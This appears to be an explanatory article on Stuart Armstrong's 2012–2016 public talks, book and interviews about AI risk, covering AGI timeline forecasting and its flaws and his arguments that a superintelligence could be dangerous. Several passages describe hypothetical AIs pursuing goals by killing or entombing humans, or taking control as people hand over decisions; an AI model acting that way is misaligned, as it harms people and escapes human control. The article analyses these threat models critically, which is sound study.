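# Stuart Armstrong's public explanations of AI risk, 2012 to 2016

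## Who was Stuart Armstrong, and where did he speak to the public?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who worked in the 2010s at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. Between 2012 and 2016 he gave talks, wrote a short book and some articles, and did many interviews about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He mainly argued that a machine more intelligent than people could be deadly without any malice, and that nobody, including experts, knew when such a machine would arrive. The best-known person at the institute was its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject famous. Armstrong was already explaining it to radio listeners and newspaper readers in the months before the book came out.

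### Background and institute

In October 2012, Armstrong gave the talk *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. The moderator introduced him as having a background in advanced mathematics and computational biochemistry. According to the podcast host Nikola Danaylov in *Stuart Armstrong* (2014), Armstrong was born in Quebec in 1979 and took an Oxford doctorate in parabolic geometry. His thesis was on holonomy, roughly the study of how much a frame of reference has turned after being carried round a loop back to its start. He then moved to biochemistry and designed quick ways of comparing molecules by computer, so that chemists could pick out promising medicines before testing any in a laboratory. By 2012 his interests had shifted again, to decision theory and to the problem of giving an artificial mind human values that humans have only partly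 worked out.

Armstrong held a James Martin research fellowship. Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for FHI, as Tom Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). The first grant covered a few people for three years. Bostrom wanted clever generalists who could work where no method yet existed, and he did not require them to teach. Armstrong, a geometer who had gone into drug screening, was a natural fit. In its early years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and secondarily on catastrophic risks. AI became central only in the early 2010s. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after what its farewell statement called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy.

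The public had heard very little about AI risk when Armstrong started, according to the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study prepared for Britain's national research assessment. It describes "a distinct lack of rigorous mainstream and academic exploration" before *Superintelligence*. The case study was claiming credit for that book, which had sold over 250,000 copies, so its account of the earlier neglect may be somewhat exaggerated. Armstrong made a similar point in a 2014 interview with The Next Web, *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all*, saying he thought academics had published more papers on dung beetles, or on Star Trek, than on the risk of human extinction.

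Students of AI could have met this question twenty years earlier. Calum Chace points out in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ended his standard 1994 textbook on AI with a chapter called "What if we succeed?". People outside the field had fewer chances to encounter the question. Even the press work that the Future of Humanity Institute listed for its staff in those earlier years was largely about brain-boosting drugs and life extension.

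### Four terms

Most AI systems of the time did one job. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gave chess programs and search-engine rankings as examples. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Armstrong often just called this "AI", which can sound odd now. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?* (2015), an article for General Electric's website, he wrote that "we have never built AI", meaning AGI.

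A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every field. An AGI is not necessarily a superintelligence, but Armstrong thought it might lead to one, because a digital mind might run faster than a brain and rewrite its own algorithms. FHI called this kind of rapid climb an "intelligence explosion", but it was popularly known as "the Singularity". Armstrong told the city magazine Totally Dublin, for *Entry Level* (2014), that the popular term was fine but had connotations that were "not-quite religious, but pretty close".

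In the abstract for his 2015 talk *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, Armstrong defined existential risks as those that threaten the survival of the human species or could dramatically curtail its potential. The second part of this definition covers a collapse that left survivors but no hope of recovery. In interviews he mostly meant threats to the species' survival, which is a hard standard to meet. He thought even a nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive.

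Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, is another way to build a thinking machine. As Armstrong explained at the 2012 Summit, you slice up a brain, scan it, construct a model from the scans and run the model on a computer. If it worked, the result would be a human mind on new hardware, whereas an AGI programmed from scratch might have nothing human about it. Armstrong gave different dates for the two and had different worries about them, so it matters which one he is discussing.

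### Which appearances were his

FHI's archived list of media work combines entries for all its staff and mostly omits their names. Some entries are in the first person, such as the interviews about "my work with Giving What We Can". A reader can tell who "my" refers to only by knowing that Armstrong's colleague Toby Ord co-founded that charity.

It is easy to guess wrongly who the guest was. One entry is a podcast on "thinking carefully about artificial intelligence" from March 2014, the same month as Armstrong's Next Web interview, but the guest was another researcher, Daniel Dewey, who is named in a fuller entry from the Future of Humanity Institute. The posting dates don't help either, because the institute's staff put up a separate page for that podcast, *Episode 44* (2015), almost twenty-one months after the broadcast. The list also leaves out the Summit talk, the Next Web interview,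 Danaylov's podcast and the 2015 talk, so an appearance missing from it may still have happened.

The table below therefore credits Armstrong with an entry from the list only where a second source names him. It includes an online Wired piece headed "AI uprising: humans will be outsourced, not obliterated" because readers on the forum LessWrong discussed his quotations in *Short article on AI in UK online Wired*. The Wired piece has no date, but the entries near it in the list seem to be from 2012. The table also includes a bare entry for *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, because the Oxford Martin School, the body within the university that housed FHI, named him as the speaker in a news story. FHI's publications page credits him with *Life in the fishbowl* (2013), an essay on surveillance for the magazine Aeon. The table omits another Wired entry, "Predicting the future of artificial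 intelligence", which sounds very much like him, because no second source links him to it.

Some dates took working out:

- The organisers' bulletin, MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), fixes the Summit to 13 and 14 October. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)
- For the radio interview the day comes from a London campaign blog. The Brent Cross Coalition's *Advances in artificial intelligence could lead to mass unemployment, warn experts* (2014) is a copy of The Independent's report, posted on 29 January.
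- The video of a summer-school lecture, the Oxford Martin School's *A little talk about the future* (2013), bears the date 1 August. But the Future of Humanity Institute's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong's "A little talk about the Future"* (2013) links to a web page from July, so he had given the lecture by then.
- Metro US's *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?* has no date, but the interviewer mentions that the film *Transcendence* is "coming out soon", which means early 2014.

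Some other items are not, or may not be, separate appearances. HuffPost UK's *Artificial Intelligence Poses 'Extinction Risk' To Humanity Says Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong* retells the Next Web interview. TimesLIVE's newspaper story *Machines will take over and destroy us* (2015) shares a quotation with HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*. HotHardware's writer credits the quotation to The Telegraph, so both articles go in one row.

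London Futurists (2014) announced four speakers for an online panel it organised in May 2014. Afterwards, Danaylov's *London Futurists Hangout On Air* (2014) listed three, including Armstrong. The last row of the table, a borderline case, concerns a technical paper that Armstrong wrote with a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, about machines that do not learn to resist interruption. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Armstrong*, over 100 media articles covered that work.

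| Date | Outlet or event | Form | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Wired, online | Article quoting him | AI and other extinction risks | *Short article on AI in UK online Wired* |
| 13–14 October 2012 | Singularity Summit, San Francisco | Talk | How people predict AGI | Armstrong; MIRI |
| February 2013 | Aeon, "Omens" by Ross Andersen | Short part in an essay | Human extinction | The essay; Future of Humanity Institute for the month |
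| By July 2013 | IARU Summer School on the Ethics of Technology | Talk | FHI's research areas | Oxford Martin School; Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2013 | Aeon | Essay by him | Life under total surveillance | Armstrong |
| January 2014 | *Today*, BBC Radio 4 | Interview | Jobs, surveillance, Google and DeepMind | Oxford Martin School; Brent Cross Coalition |
| 2014, by 4 May | *Smarter Than Us* | Short book | Why AI could be dangerous | London Futurists |
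| 8 March 2014 | The Next Web | Interview | Extinction, jobs, uncertainty | The Next Web |
| Early 2014 | Metro World News | Interview | AI risk and two films | Metro US |
| 4 May 2014 | London Futurists, online | Panel | "Terminator or Transcendence?" | Danaylov |
| 27 May 2014 (posted) | "Singularity 1 on 1" | Podcast | Existential risks, AI safety | Danaylov |
| 21 October 2014 | Totally Dublin | Interview | Intelligence explosion | Totally Dublin |
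| June 2015 | The Telegraph and others | Newspaper quotation | Machines taking control | TimesLIVE; HotHardware |
| 2 October 2015 | General Electric's website | Article by him | Uncertainty as a reason for care | Armstrong |
| 21 November 2015 | TEDxUniversityofNicosia, Cyprus | Talk | Existential risks and abundance | Armstrong |
| June 2016 | Various media | Press coverage of a paper | Interruptible AI | University of Oxford; Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |

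Six of the sixteen rows fall between January and May 2014, before *Superintelligence* was published that summer, so Bostrom's book cannot explain them. The occasions were Google's recent £400 million purchase of DeepMind and the films *Her* and *Transcendence*, which gave entertainment writers a reason to call an AI expert. Oxford's account that one book ended a silence is probably right about scholarship but slightly oversimplifies the press coverage.

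### The hopeful half

The May 2014 panel began with the three guests pointing out flaws in *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer. David Wood of London Futurists chaired the panel, as Chace, another panellist, notes in *Terminator or Transcendence*. The discussion lasted about ninety minutes and covered timelines, the Turing test, and the speakers' hopes and fears for the future. Danaylov enjoyed it enough to invite Armstrong onto his podcast.

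That conversation covered Armstrong's move from hard science to futurism, the major existential risks, how anyone could know that an AI was safe, and humanity's chances of survival. Danaylov's favourite line was Armstrong's remark that the future "is probably going to be wonderful" so long as we don't "get whacked by the existential risks".

Eighteen months later Armstrong made a similar promise to a general audience at TEDxUniversityofNicosia. In his abstract he called AI risk the least understood of the existential risks and potentially the deadliest, because AIs could be very powerful agents whose goals were not safe enough. He said the problem was hard both as philosophy and as programming, but that if people solved it, they could expect "dramatic abundance of health, wealth, and happiness".

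The two promises differ a little. On the podcast, Armstrong said the good future would "probably" arrive if humanity survived its existential risks in general. In Nicosia, he made it depend on solving the AI problem in particular, and he dropped the "probably". Presumably he reasoned that an AI powerful enough to wipe people out could, with the right goals, cure and enrich them. If so, the hope raises the stakes but is no evidence that the danger is small.

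Even safe AI would not guarantee abundance for everyone, because someone would still have to share out the wealth. Armstrong expected the first effect of human-level AI to be near-total unemployment. When The Next Web's interviewer asked whether an AI could take his own job, he said it most likely could, and that people should then do whatever they found worthwhile, perhaps philosophy or traditional farming. He admitted that he didn't really know how to organise such a society.

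Armstrong later co-founded Aligned AI, a company that works on AI safety, according to ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*.

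## What did he say about when AI would arrive?

Armstrong answered this question most fully in his October 2012 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference that regularly drew more than 800 people, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. He gave a very wide range of years, which was an awkward message for that event because one of its founders, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, was famous for putting dates on future technology and was also speaking that year.

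Armstrong began with two failed predictions. The scientists behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, had more or less expected to create it in a few months of work. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. Armstrong then showed a prediction that AGI was 15 to 25 years away and asked the audience to guess who had made it. Various people had made it that year, and others had been making it for well over 25 years.

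### Why experts should be bad at this

Before showing any data, Armstrong asked how well anyone should expect experts to predict when AI will arrive. Physicists can test their theories, and even historians can study past cases. People who predict AGI have no past cases because nobody has built an AGI, so they fall back on expert opinion.

The psychologist James Shanteau found that the quality of expert judgement depends more on the task than on the expert. Armstrong picked out three of Shanteau's conditions for good judgement: whether the experts agree, whether they can break the problem into parts, and above all whether they get feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day if she was wrong, while someone who predicts AGI for 2040 has to wait until then. To illustrate disagreement, Armstrong showed the economist Paul Krugman and his Chicago opponents dismissing each other's work.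 Both sides presumably know something, but an outsider can't learn it from them while they contradict each other.

Predictors can still improve their odds of being right by breaking the problem into parts. Armstrong said that surprisingly few did this, and that many simply said they felt AI couldn't take longer than 30 years.

Other forecasters were solving an easier problem than the one they had set themselves. FHI distinguished between "grind", which comes predictably from enough people doing enough work, and "insight", which depends on a new idea. Armstrong's example of grind was the next Michael Bay blockbuster, whose release date you can estimate from how long earlier films took. His example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, because nobody could say when someone would do it. In the paper behind the talk, Armstrong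 and his co-author Kaj Sotala added that AI might be even harder to predict, since mathematicians at least knew what statement they had to prove, while nobody knew which insights AI was missing.

Armstrong called the most common mistake "Moore's law, hence AGI". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People who make this argument project the trend to the year when a computer will match the brain on some measure, such as operations per second, and conclude that AGI will arrive that year. Armstrong accepted the hardware trend as a very successful case of grind, but he objected to the last step because someone still has to work out what to run on the machine. His objection shows that the predicted date rests on an assumption, usually unstated, that no new idea is needed, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

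### The 95 predictions

Armstrong used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for AGI. Few were in a convenient form, so he reduced each to a single "median" year. *AI timeline prediction data* explains his rules. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50 percent chance, or the middle expert's date in a survey. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted. He admitted that a phrase like "within thirty years" called for a judgement, and he invited readers to produce their own estimates. One of the 95 was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

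The dates he plotted varied widely, with 20 years between two typical predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later gave a standard deviation of 26 years, leaving out dates beyond 2100. Some of that spread is understandable, because the plot pools six decades of predictions and someone writing in 2010 knew things that someone writing in 1965 did not. But it is harder to excuse the fact that the dates showed no sign of converging.

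Armstrong also tested two popular theories about why the predictions were so poor. One of them, the "Maes-Garreau law", says that people predict AGI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancies for 55 of the predictors, and only 12 of them had named a year within five years of their expected death. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a study guide to Bostrom's book, tests the law again on an edited version of the data. If the law held, older people should expect a shorter wait, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only -0.017.

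The other theory is that people always predict AGI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to be worth funding but far enough off that they won't soon be proved wrong. This theory fit the predictions better, with about a third falling in that range, although that alone can't show whether the predictors were choosing a safe date or believed what they said.

Armstrong then told the Summit that experts and non-experts seemed to be predicting the same delays. He had no good basis for this. In May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, exposed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016). She pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column saying who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons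 and non-experts who relied on experts. The label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were among five people who appeared in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that she was right. AI Impacts had already sorted the predictors into four rough groups, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group had placed AGI. Grace published his figures with her correction:

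| Group | AGI in 10–25 years | AGI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a lot, though each is small. People trying to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more, or the work may have attracted optimists. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured the 10-to-25-year range. That range had a clear lead among AGI researchers and futurists, but only a narrow one among other AI researchers.

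The wrong claim circulated for four years, and Armstrong and his co-authors repeated it in their 2014 paper. The rest of the case is stronger. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, listed three lines of evidence that the error didn't affect: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that this kind of skill is hard to learn. The error also doesn't affect the Maes-Garreau result or the overall cluster at 15 to 25 years, since neither depends on who was an expert.

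Another comparison in the talk was weak for a different reason. Armstrong showed that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and suggested that current predictors were making the old mistakes. But only predictions that named early dates could have failed by 2012, so the failures are a skewed sample of what people used to think. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is different from comparing old ones with new ones. The project's *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reached a milder overall verdict than Armstrong's, that such predictions are less reliable than many kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". That seems fairer than calling them worthless, given the evidence left after the correction.

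### Five to a hundred years

Armstrong advised spreading the uncertainty across many dates. He said that anyone who insisted on 2040 was claiming to know better than everyone who gave another date, and would need extraordinary evidence. In his blog summary *Singularity Summit*, he warned readers not to rely on their own hunches, which he said were as good as an expert's, "which is to say, not any good at all".

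Armstrong used whole-brain emulation to show how uncertain AI timelines should be. He considered its timelines the best available because people had broken the task into steps and argued that each was a matter of hard, routine work. His colleague Anders Sandberg had run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values for the unknown quantities and record the resulting dates. Under three different scenarios, the dates spread across the whole century. Armstrong argued that other predictions should be at least as uncertain.

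That is reasonable as a warning against precision, but it leaves out that AGI could come by any of several routes and arrives when the first succeeds. A second route can only bring the date forward, so uncertainty about emulation doesn't apply directly to AGI.

A listener asked whether he meant that AGI would come later than people thought. Armstrong said it could come later or sooner, because a crucial insight might turn up tomorrow. He gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive in 5 to 100 years, an estimate he called "not fully formalized". The talk was in 2012, so the range runs from 2017 to 2112.

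*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts from those years, found that the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. That date was well within Armstrong's range, though he distrusted such experts. He disagreed with them mostly about how sure anyone could be.

### What developers owed the sceptics

Armstrong thought philosophers had described what AGI would be like better than anyone had predicted when it would arrive, provided their claims were toned down. For example, Dreyfus had argued that computers couldn't cope with ambiguity. Armstrong said that adding "using 1965 AI approaches" made the claim both reasonable and true.

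Armstrong also narrowed what he called the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky thesis", after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. The strong form of the thesis is that highly intelligent AGIs will generally behave dangerously. Armstrong called this a massive oversimplification, but useful in the way that supply and demand curves are. He reduced it to the claim that many AGI designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways, and added that programmers should show moderate sceptics that their design is safe. He said they didn't have to convince Omohundro or Yudkowsky, just someone other than their own team or their own mother, and he questioned why they would go ahead if they couldn't do that.

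In the 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues judged the weak claim almost certainly true and listed what the strong one would need. For example, a believer in the strong claim has to explain why machines would differ from the many clever people who have no wish to gather power or improve themselves. They also counted it in the thesis's favour that critics kept offering easy refutations and its defenders kept finding flaws in them. That is weaker support, because the defenders themselves were judging the refutations.

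The demand on programmers needs no date for AGI, and this let Armstrong be agnostic about timing and still insist on caution.

### The same argument in 2014 and 2015

He told The Next Web in March 2014 that AI programmed from scratch might be centuries away, but that anyone who thought it might come in a century should also think it might come in five years. He thought the arguments that it would never happen, or not soon, were also weak. Someone might find a fairly neat algorithm, feed it a lot of data, discover that it generalised well, and then "poof", though he thought this unlikely any time soon. He still considered the timeline for emulation "more solid", and plausible within a century, because researchers knew their goal and had clear paths to it.

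He also compared AI with climate change. Wider uncertainty usually makes very bad outcomes more likely too, but people hear that they are safe when opponents of climate action say the science is uncertain. He said that uncertainty about AI likewise doesn't mean it's safe.

In an October 2015 article for General Electric, Armstrong wrote that it would be absurd to give a probability above 90 percent that AI was a danger to humanity, and equally absurd to go below 10 percent for a serious threat. He considered 10 percent ample reason to work on the problem. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the risk would have to show that it was tiny, he argued, and even a 0.001 percent chance of extinction meant 700,000 expected deaths. The correct figure for a world of seven billion is 70,000, but the error doesn't hurt his argument, since he thought nobody could justify a probability that low. He added that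 people who claim only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong turn out to be wrong about 15 percent of the time.

### Does ignorance justify concern?

In August 2012, a reader commented on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), an early write-up of the data, that the experts don't know and the reader knew even less, so the reader shouldn't base any decisions on these arguments. Another commenter answered that this was itself a decision based on them. Someone who ignores AI risk is acting as though the risk were small, and ignorance doesn't justify that assumption either.

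This argument is a reason not to be complacent, but it doesn't justify a figure of 10 percent. Armstrong called anything lower absurd but never derived the figure. If ignorance alone were enough to justify a 10 percent minimum, the same minimum would apply to every untested disaster story. His wording also shifts from "a danger" to "a serious threat" to a "deadly threat", and a person might well give those three different odds.

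The concern comes from his other claims in the article, that people dominate the earth because of their intelligence and that an AI might match or exceed it and make copies of itself. Those are reasons to think the danger plausible. Whether they are good reasons depends on what machines and their goals would be like, which we can't learn from the error bars on an arrival date.

Once the danger is plausible, though, uncertainty about the date does matter. Wider error bars make both 2017 and 2110 more likely, but being unprepared for an early arrival is worse than preparing too soon. If people prepare and AGI comes late, they have wasted some effort, but if it comes early and they haven't prepared, they may get no second try. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reason in much the same way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation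 RAND. Defence planners argue about how likely an attack is, but they don't wait to agree before preparing for it. The scenarios they prepare for still have to be plausible and consequential, so ignorance alone doesn't justify preparing there either.

### What has happened since

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

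Hardly anyone expected it so soon. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock and Karger (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. It took about a year. The Riemann hypothesis wasn't the first, because OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September. This fits Armstrong's view that nobody can say when an insight will come, though one early success doesn't prove a 60 percent forecast wrong.

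It also complicates the line between grind and insight, which Armstrong and his co-authors had conceded was a matter of degree. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. That sounds like insight, though the seventeen million lines that no human can read sound more like grind. If machines can turn computing power into new ideas, the timing of insights may become easier to predict than it was in 2012, and "Moore's law, hence AGI" may look a little less foolish. But the machines themselves still depended on ideas about how to train them, and a hardware chart could not have predicted when those ideas would arrive.

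Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the systems now proving theorems are models trained on enormous amounts of data. Armstrong described that route in 2014, in his remark about a neat algorithm, while giving emulation the firmer timeline. He said only that emulation was easier to date, and the century he allowed for it hasn't passed. But a task with clear steps can still be slow, and he gave his listeners little reason to expect the vaguer route to get so far ahead. The "poof" was also wrong, because trained models improved over years, and fairly regularly as their makers added computing power.

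Forecasters still lack the feedback they need, according to Shanteau's work. Sarma and colleagues found that too few forecasts have been resolved to judge anyone's calibration, and that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data. In the latest large expert survey they cite, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. Prediction markets now centre on the 2030s. These dates are well inside Armstrong's range, as are nearly all the others now proposed.

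## Why did he think a more intelligent machine could be dangerous?

Armstrong told The Next Web that AIs could become very intelligent and therefore very powerful, and that it is extremely hard to give something that powerful motives that lead to a safe outcome. His argument depends on both claims, because a powerful machine with safe goals would be welcome and a weak one with bad goals would only be a nuisance.

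### Intelligence and power

Armstrong gave his shortest argument for the first step to the journalist Ross Andersen for *Omens*, a 2013 Aeon essay on human extinction. He said that the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "is tiny", yet there were seven billion humans while chimpanzees had a permanent place on the endangered species list. He concluded that a fairly small advantage in intelligence could "quickly compound and become decisive".

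Andersen quotes Armstrong only that once, and the essay's argument about AI comes mainly from Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, a former Google engineer who had joined FHI. Dewey argued that intelligence could go far beyond ours, which the chimpanzee comparison assumes. He said the ancient Greeks had everything they needed to discover natural selection, yet it still took people thousands of years. He also argued that most goals, if a machine pursues them hard enough, are incompatible with human existence, because the machine might take the Earth apart to build solar panels and give us no more thought than builders give an ant colony. Andersen also spends a long passage on why people couldn't count on keeping a superintelligence locked up, and the blogger Jason Kottke, in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, called part of it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months".

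Elsewhere Armstrong usually began by telling people to forget the Terminator. He told Metro US that it was just an armoured bear, a big thing that can hit you and take a lot of damage. He told The Next Web that he'd be scared by a robot that could walk into a bar and walk out with all the men and women on its arms, and by machines becoming better than people at politics, economics and research. The bar example is a joke, but a machine that can persuade people could be dangerous without being physically strong.

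Armstrong used arithmetic to show how much even a human-level AI could do. If someone copied it a hundred times, trained each copy in a different profession, and then copied each trained professional a hundred times, they would have 10,000 highly skilled employees, perhaps within a week. Another round of copying would give them a million. Every human surgeon has to learn surgery from scratch, but the AI's owner would only have to train one surgeon and copy it. Armstrong left out the computers that someone would have to build and power for every copy. But his example assumes only human-level ability and copying, which makes it stronger than the chimpanzee comparison.

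He also thought AI was unusual in being able to kill everyone. He could imagine a nuclear war, with fallout and a nuclear winter, killing 90 or 95 percent of humanity, or 99 percent at a stretch, and he said pandemics had the same limit. But if an AI killed 95 percent of people, he thought the other 5 percent would die soon after. He didn't explain why, but presumably a hostile AI, unlike fallout, would search for survivors.

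Andersen's essay supports the first half of that comparison. The world's warheads couldn't target every human being, and Kuwait's oil fields burned for ten months without sending much smoke into the stratosphere, which it would have to reach to cause a nuclear winter. Humanity also recovered after the Toba supereruption some 70,000 years ago left a few thousand breeding pairs. The second half starts from "if AI went bad", so it describes how severe the disaster would be, not how likely it is. Armstrong told Metro only that he couldn't say the likelihood was below 1 percent.

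### What separated us from chimpanzees

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the chimpanzee comparison is misleading. In his view, humans pulled ahead through symbolic language and through technology that each generation improves, and gaining these for the first time is a step that can't be repeated. For example, a more intelligent physicist could predict the motion of the planets a little more accurately, but could not repeat the advance from having no physics to having some.

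Vinding adds that these leaps came late. Early humans presumably could have learned mathematics, but they had no culture to teach it to them. Much of the gap between seven billion people and an endangered species therefore developed between early and modern humans, whose brains were much alike. This seriously undermines the word "quickly" in Armstrong's remark. If a tiny biological difference explains our success, its effects took tens of thousands of years to build up into cities and science.

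It's also doubtful that greater intelligence generally gives a species control. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on LessWrong, points out that lions and leopards kill chimpanzees fairly often, and that smarter animals don't generally control the places they live in. Humans may be the only species that does, and a single case is weak evidence for a forecast about machines.

Part of Vinding's essay addresses a different claim, that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He answers that people can already reason about a superintelligence using physics, economics and game theory. That is a good answer to the blurb for the print edition of Armstrong's book, reproduced in Literal's *Smarter Than Us*, which says humans shape the world "in ways beyond the understanding of chimpanzees". It does little to answer the remark in *Omens*, which was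 about power, because you can understand how a stronger player is beating you at chess and still lose.

Vinding puts a human beginner's chess rating at about 300 and the highest any human has reached at 2882, by Magnus Carlsen, and says a perfect machine might reach 3600. He takes this to mean that human ability covers a wide range and that the best human is fairly close to the ceiling. But by his own reckoning, a player rated 700 points below an opponent wins about 1.5 percent of the time, so Carlsen would lose nearly every game to the machine even though he would understand its moves better than almost anyone.

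The best reply to Vinding grants that people got ahead because they could store knowledge, pass it on and add to it. But we are not very good at this. An expert spends decades learning, passes on a fraction of it in books and lectures, and dies with the rest. A machine could copy everything it had learned into another machine, as in Armstrong's copied workforce, and it wouldn't have to grow old. This would give AI an advantage in the ability that Vinding credits for human success. A machine could also start from our whole written culture, while early humans had to start from nothing.

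Nobody knows how big that advantage would be. Vinding could fairly answer that new knowledge also comes from experiments, which take time no matter how many copies of the machine there are. He mainly disputes the idea that a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and he says his essay doesn't argue for complacency. He may well be right about the single AI, but Armstrong's first step doesn't depend on that scenario, because machines could also become powerful gradually and in large numbers.

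### The virus filter and the bunkers

For the second step, Armstrong asked The Next Web's readers to imagine a cunning anti-virus program that filters incoming email. Its goal is the highest possible success rate, and someone makes it superintelligent. It then works out that killing everyone and shutting down every computer would stop all emails, and therefore all viruses. It would kill people because they send emails, not out of hostility. Armstrong admitted that this was "sort of a silly example", but he thought that a great many goals would make killing all humans desirable.

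The email filter's best plan depends on how it counts success. If it counts the viruses that get through, a world without people gives it a perfect score. If it counts the viruses it catches, that world is a terrible result, and the filter does better by keeping people alive and writing more viruses to catch. This helps Armstrong's argument, since the obvious fix only replaces one bad plan with another. But the example also assumes that the filter can act anywhere in the world. *Omens* describes a chess-playing AI that is ruthless about winning but only on the chessboard, and a filter that could only delete emails would be just as confined.

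The interviewer asked whether programmers could simply add a rule against killing humans. Armstrong said the rule was far more complicated to describe than people had suspected, because someone would have to define a human, life and death. Even if programmers managed that, he said, the AI's goal would be to entomb every human in concrete bunkers 10 kilometres underground, on feeding drips, because any other action would give a less ideal outcome.

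Armstrong skipped a step in his bunker example. A rule that forbids an AI to kill limits only its own actions, and it can obey the rule by doing nothing. The bunkers follow only if the AI has to keep deaths from all causes as low as possible. But the simpler rule is hard to define, because someone has to decide whether an AI kills people when it closes a hospital or fails to warn of a flood. The more of these deaths the rule counts as killing, the closer it comes to requiring the bunkers. Armstrong seems to have had this in mind, because he concluded that people would have to give the AI an account of a good human life, or of what it may and may not interfere with.

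Armstrong's two examples support different claims. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, separated these claims while answering Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who thought such stories made no sense. One claim is that an AI can be dangerous without being hostile, just by not caring about some things we care about. The other is that it's hard to make an AI care about the right things, even for people who are trying. The virus filter illustrates the first claim, and most people will grant that an indifferent superintelligence would be bad. Armstrong needed the bunker example to show the second, which is the claim people dispute.

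He thought whole-brain emulation would avoid this problem, because an uploaded human wouldn't take "keep humans safe" to mean something pathological. People would instead have to restrain an extremely powerful human, which they have at least some experience doing.

### *Smarter Than Us*

A few weeks before the interview, Armstrong had made the same case for lay readers in *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a book of about sixty pages. MIRI announced the book on 17 February in *New eBook* (2014) and said it had commissioned the work. Readers could pay any amount for the download, including nothing, and the proceeds went to MIRI's research.

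In the book, Armstrong again compares the Terminator to an armoured bear, this time one with weapons. He explains that it resembles the lions and bears our ancestors feared on the savanna, so we are primed to fear the wrong thing. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a very intelligent machine can have a stupid or cruel goal.

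He then picks out social, technological and economic ability, and argues that an AI with superhuman skill in any one of them would quite likely come to dominate the world. This also depends on the assumption that an AI that reached human level in one of these skills would soon surpass it. People would hand over more and more decisions, without the machine having to seize anything, until they were "out of the loop for all but a few key decisions".

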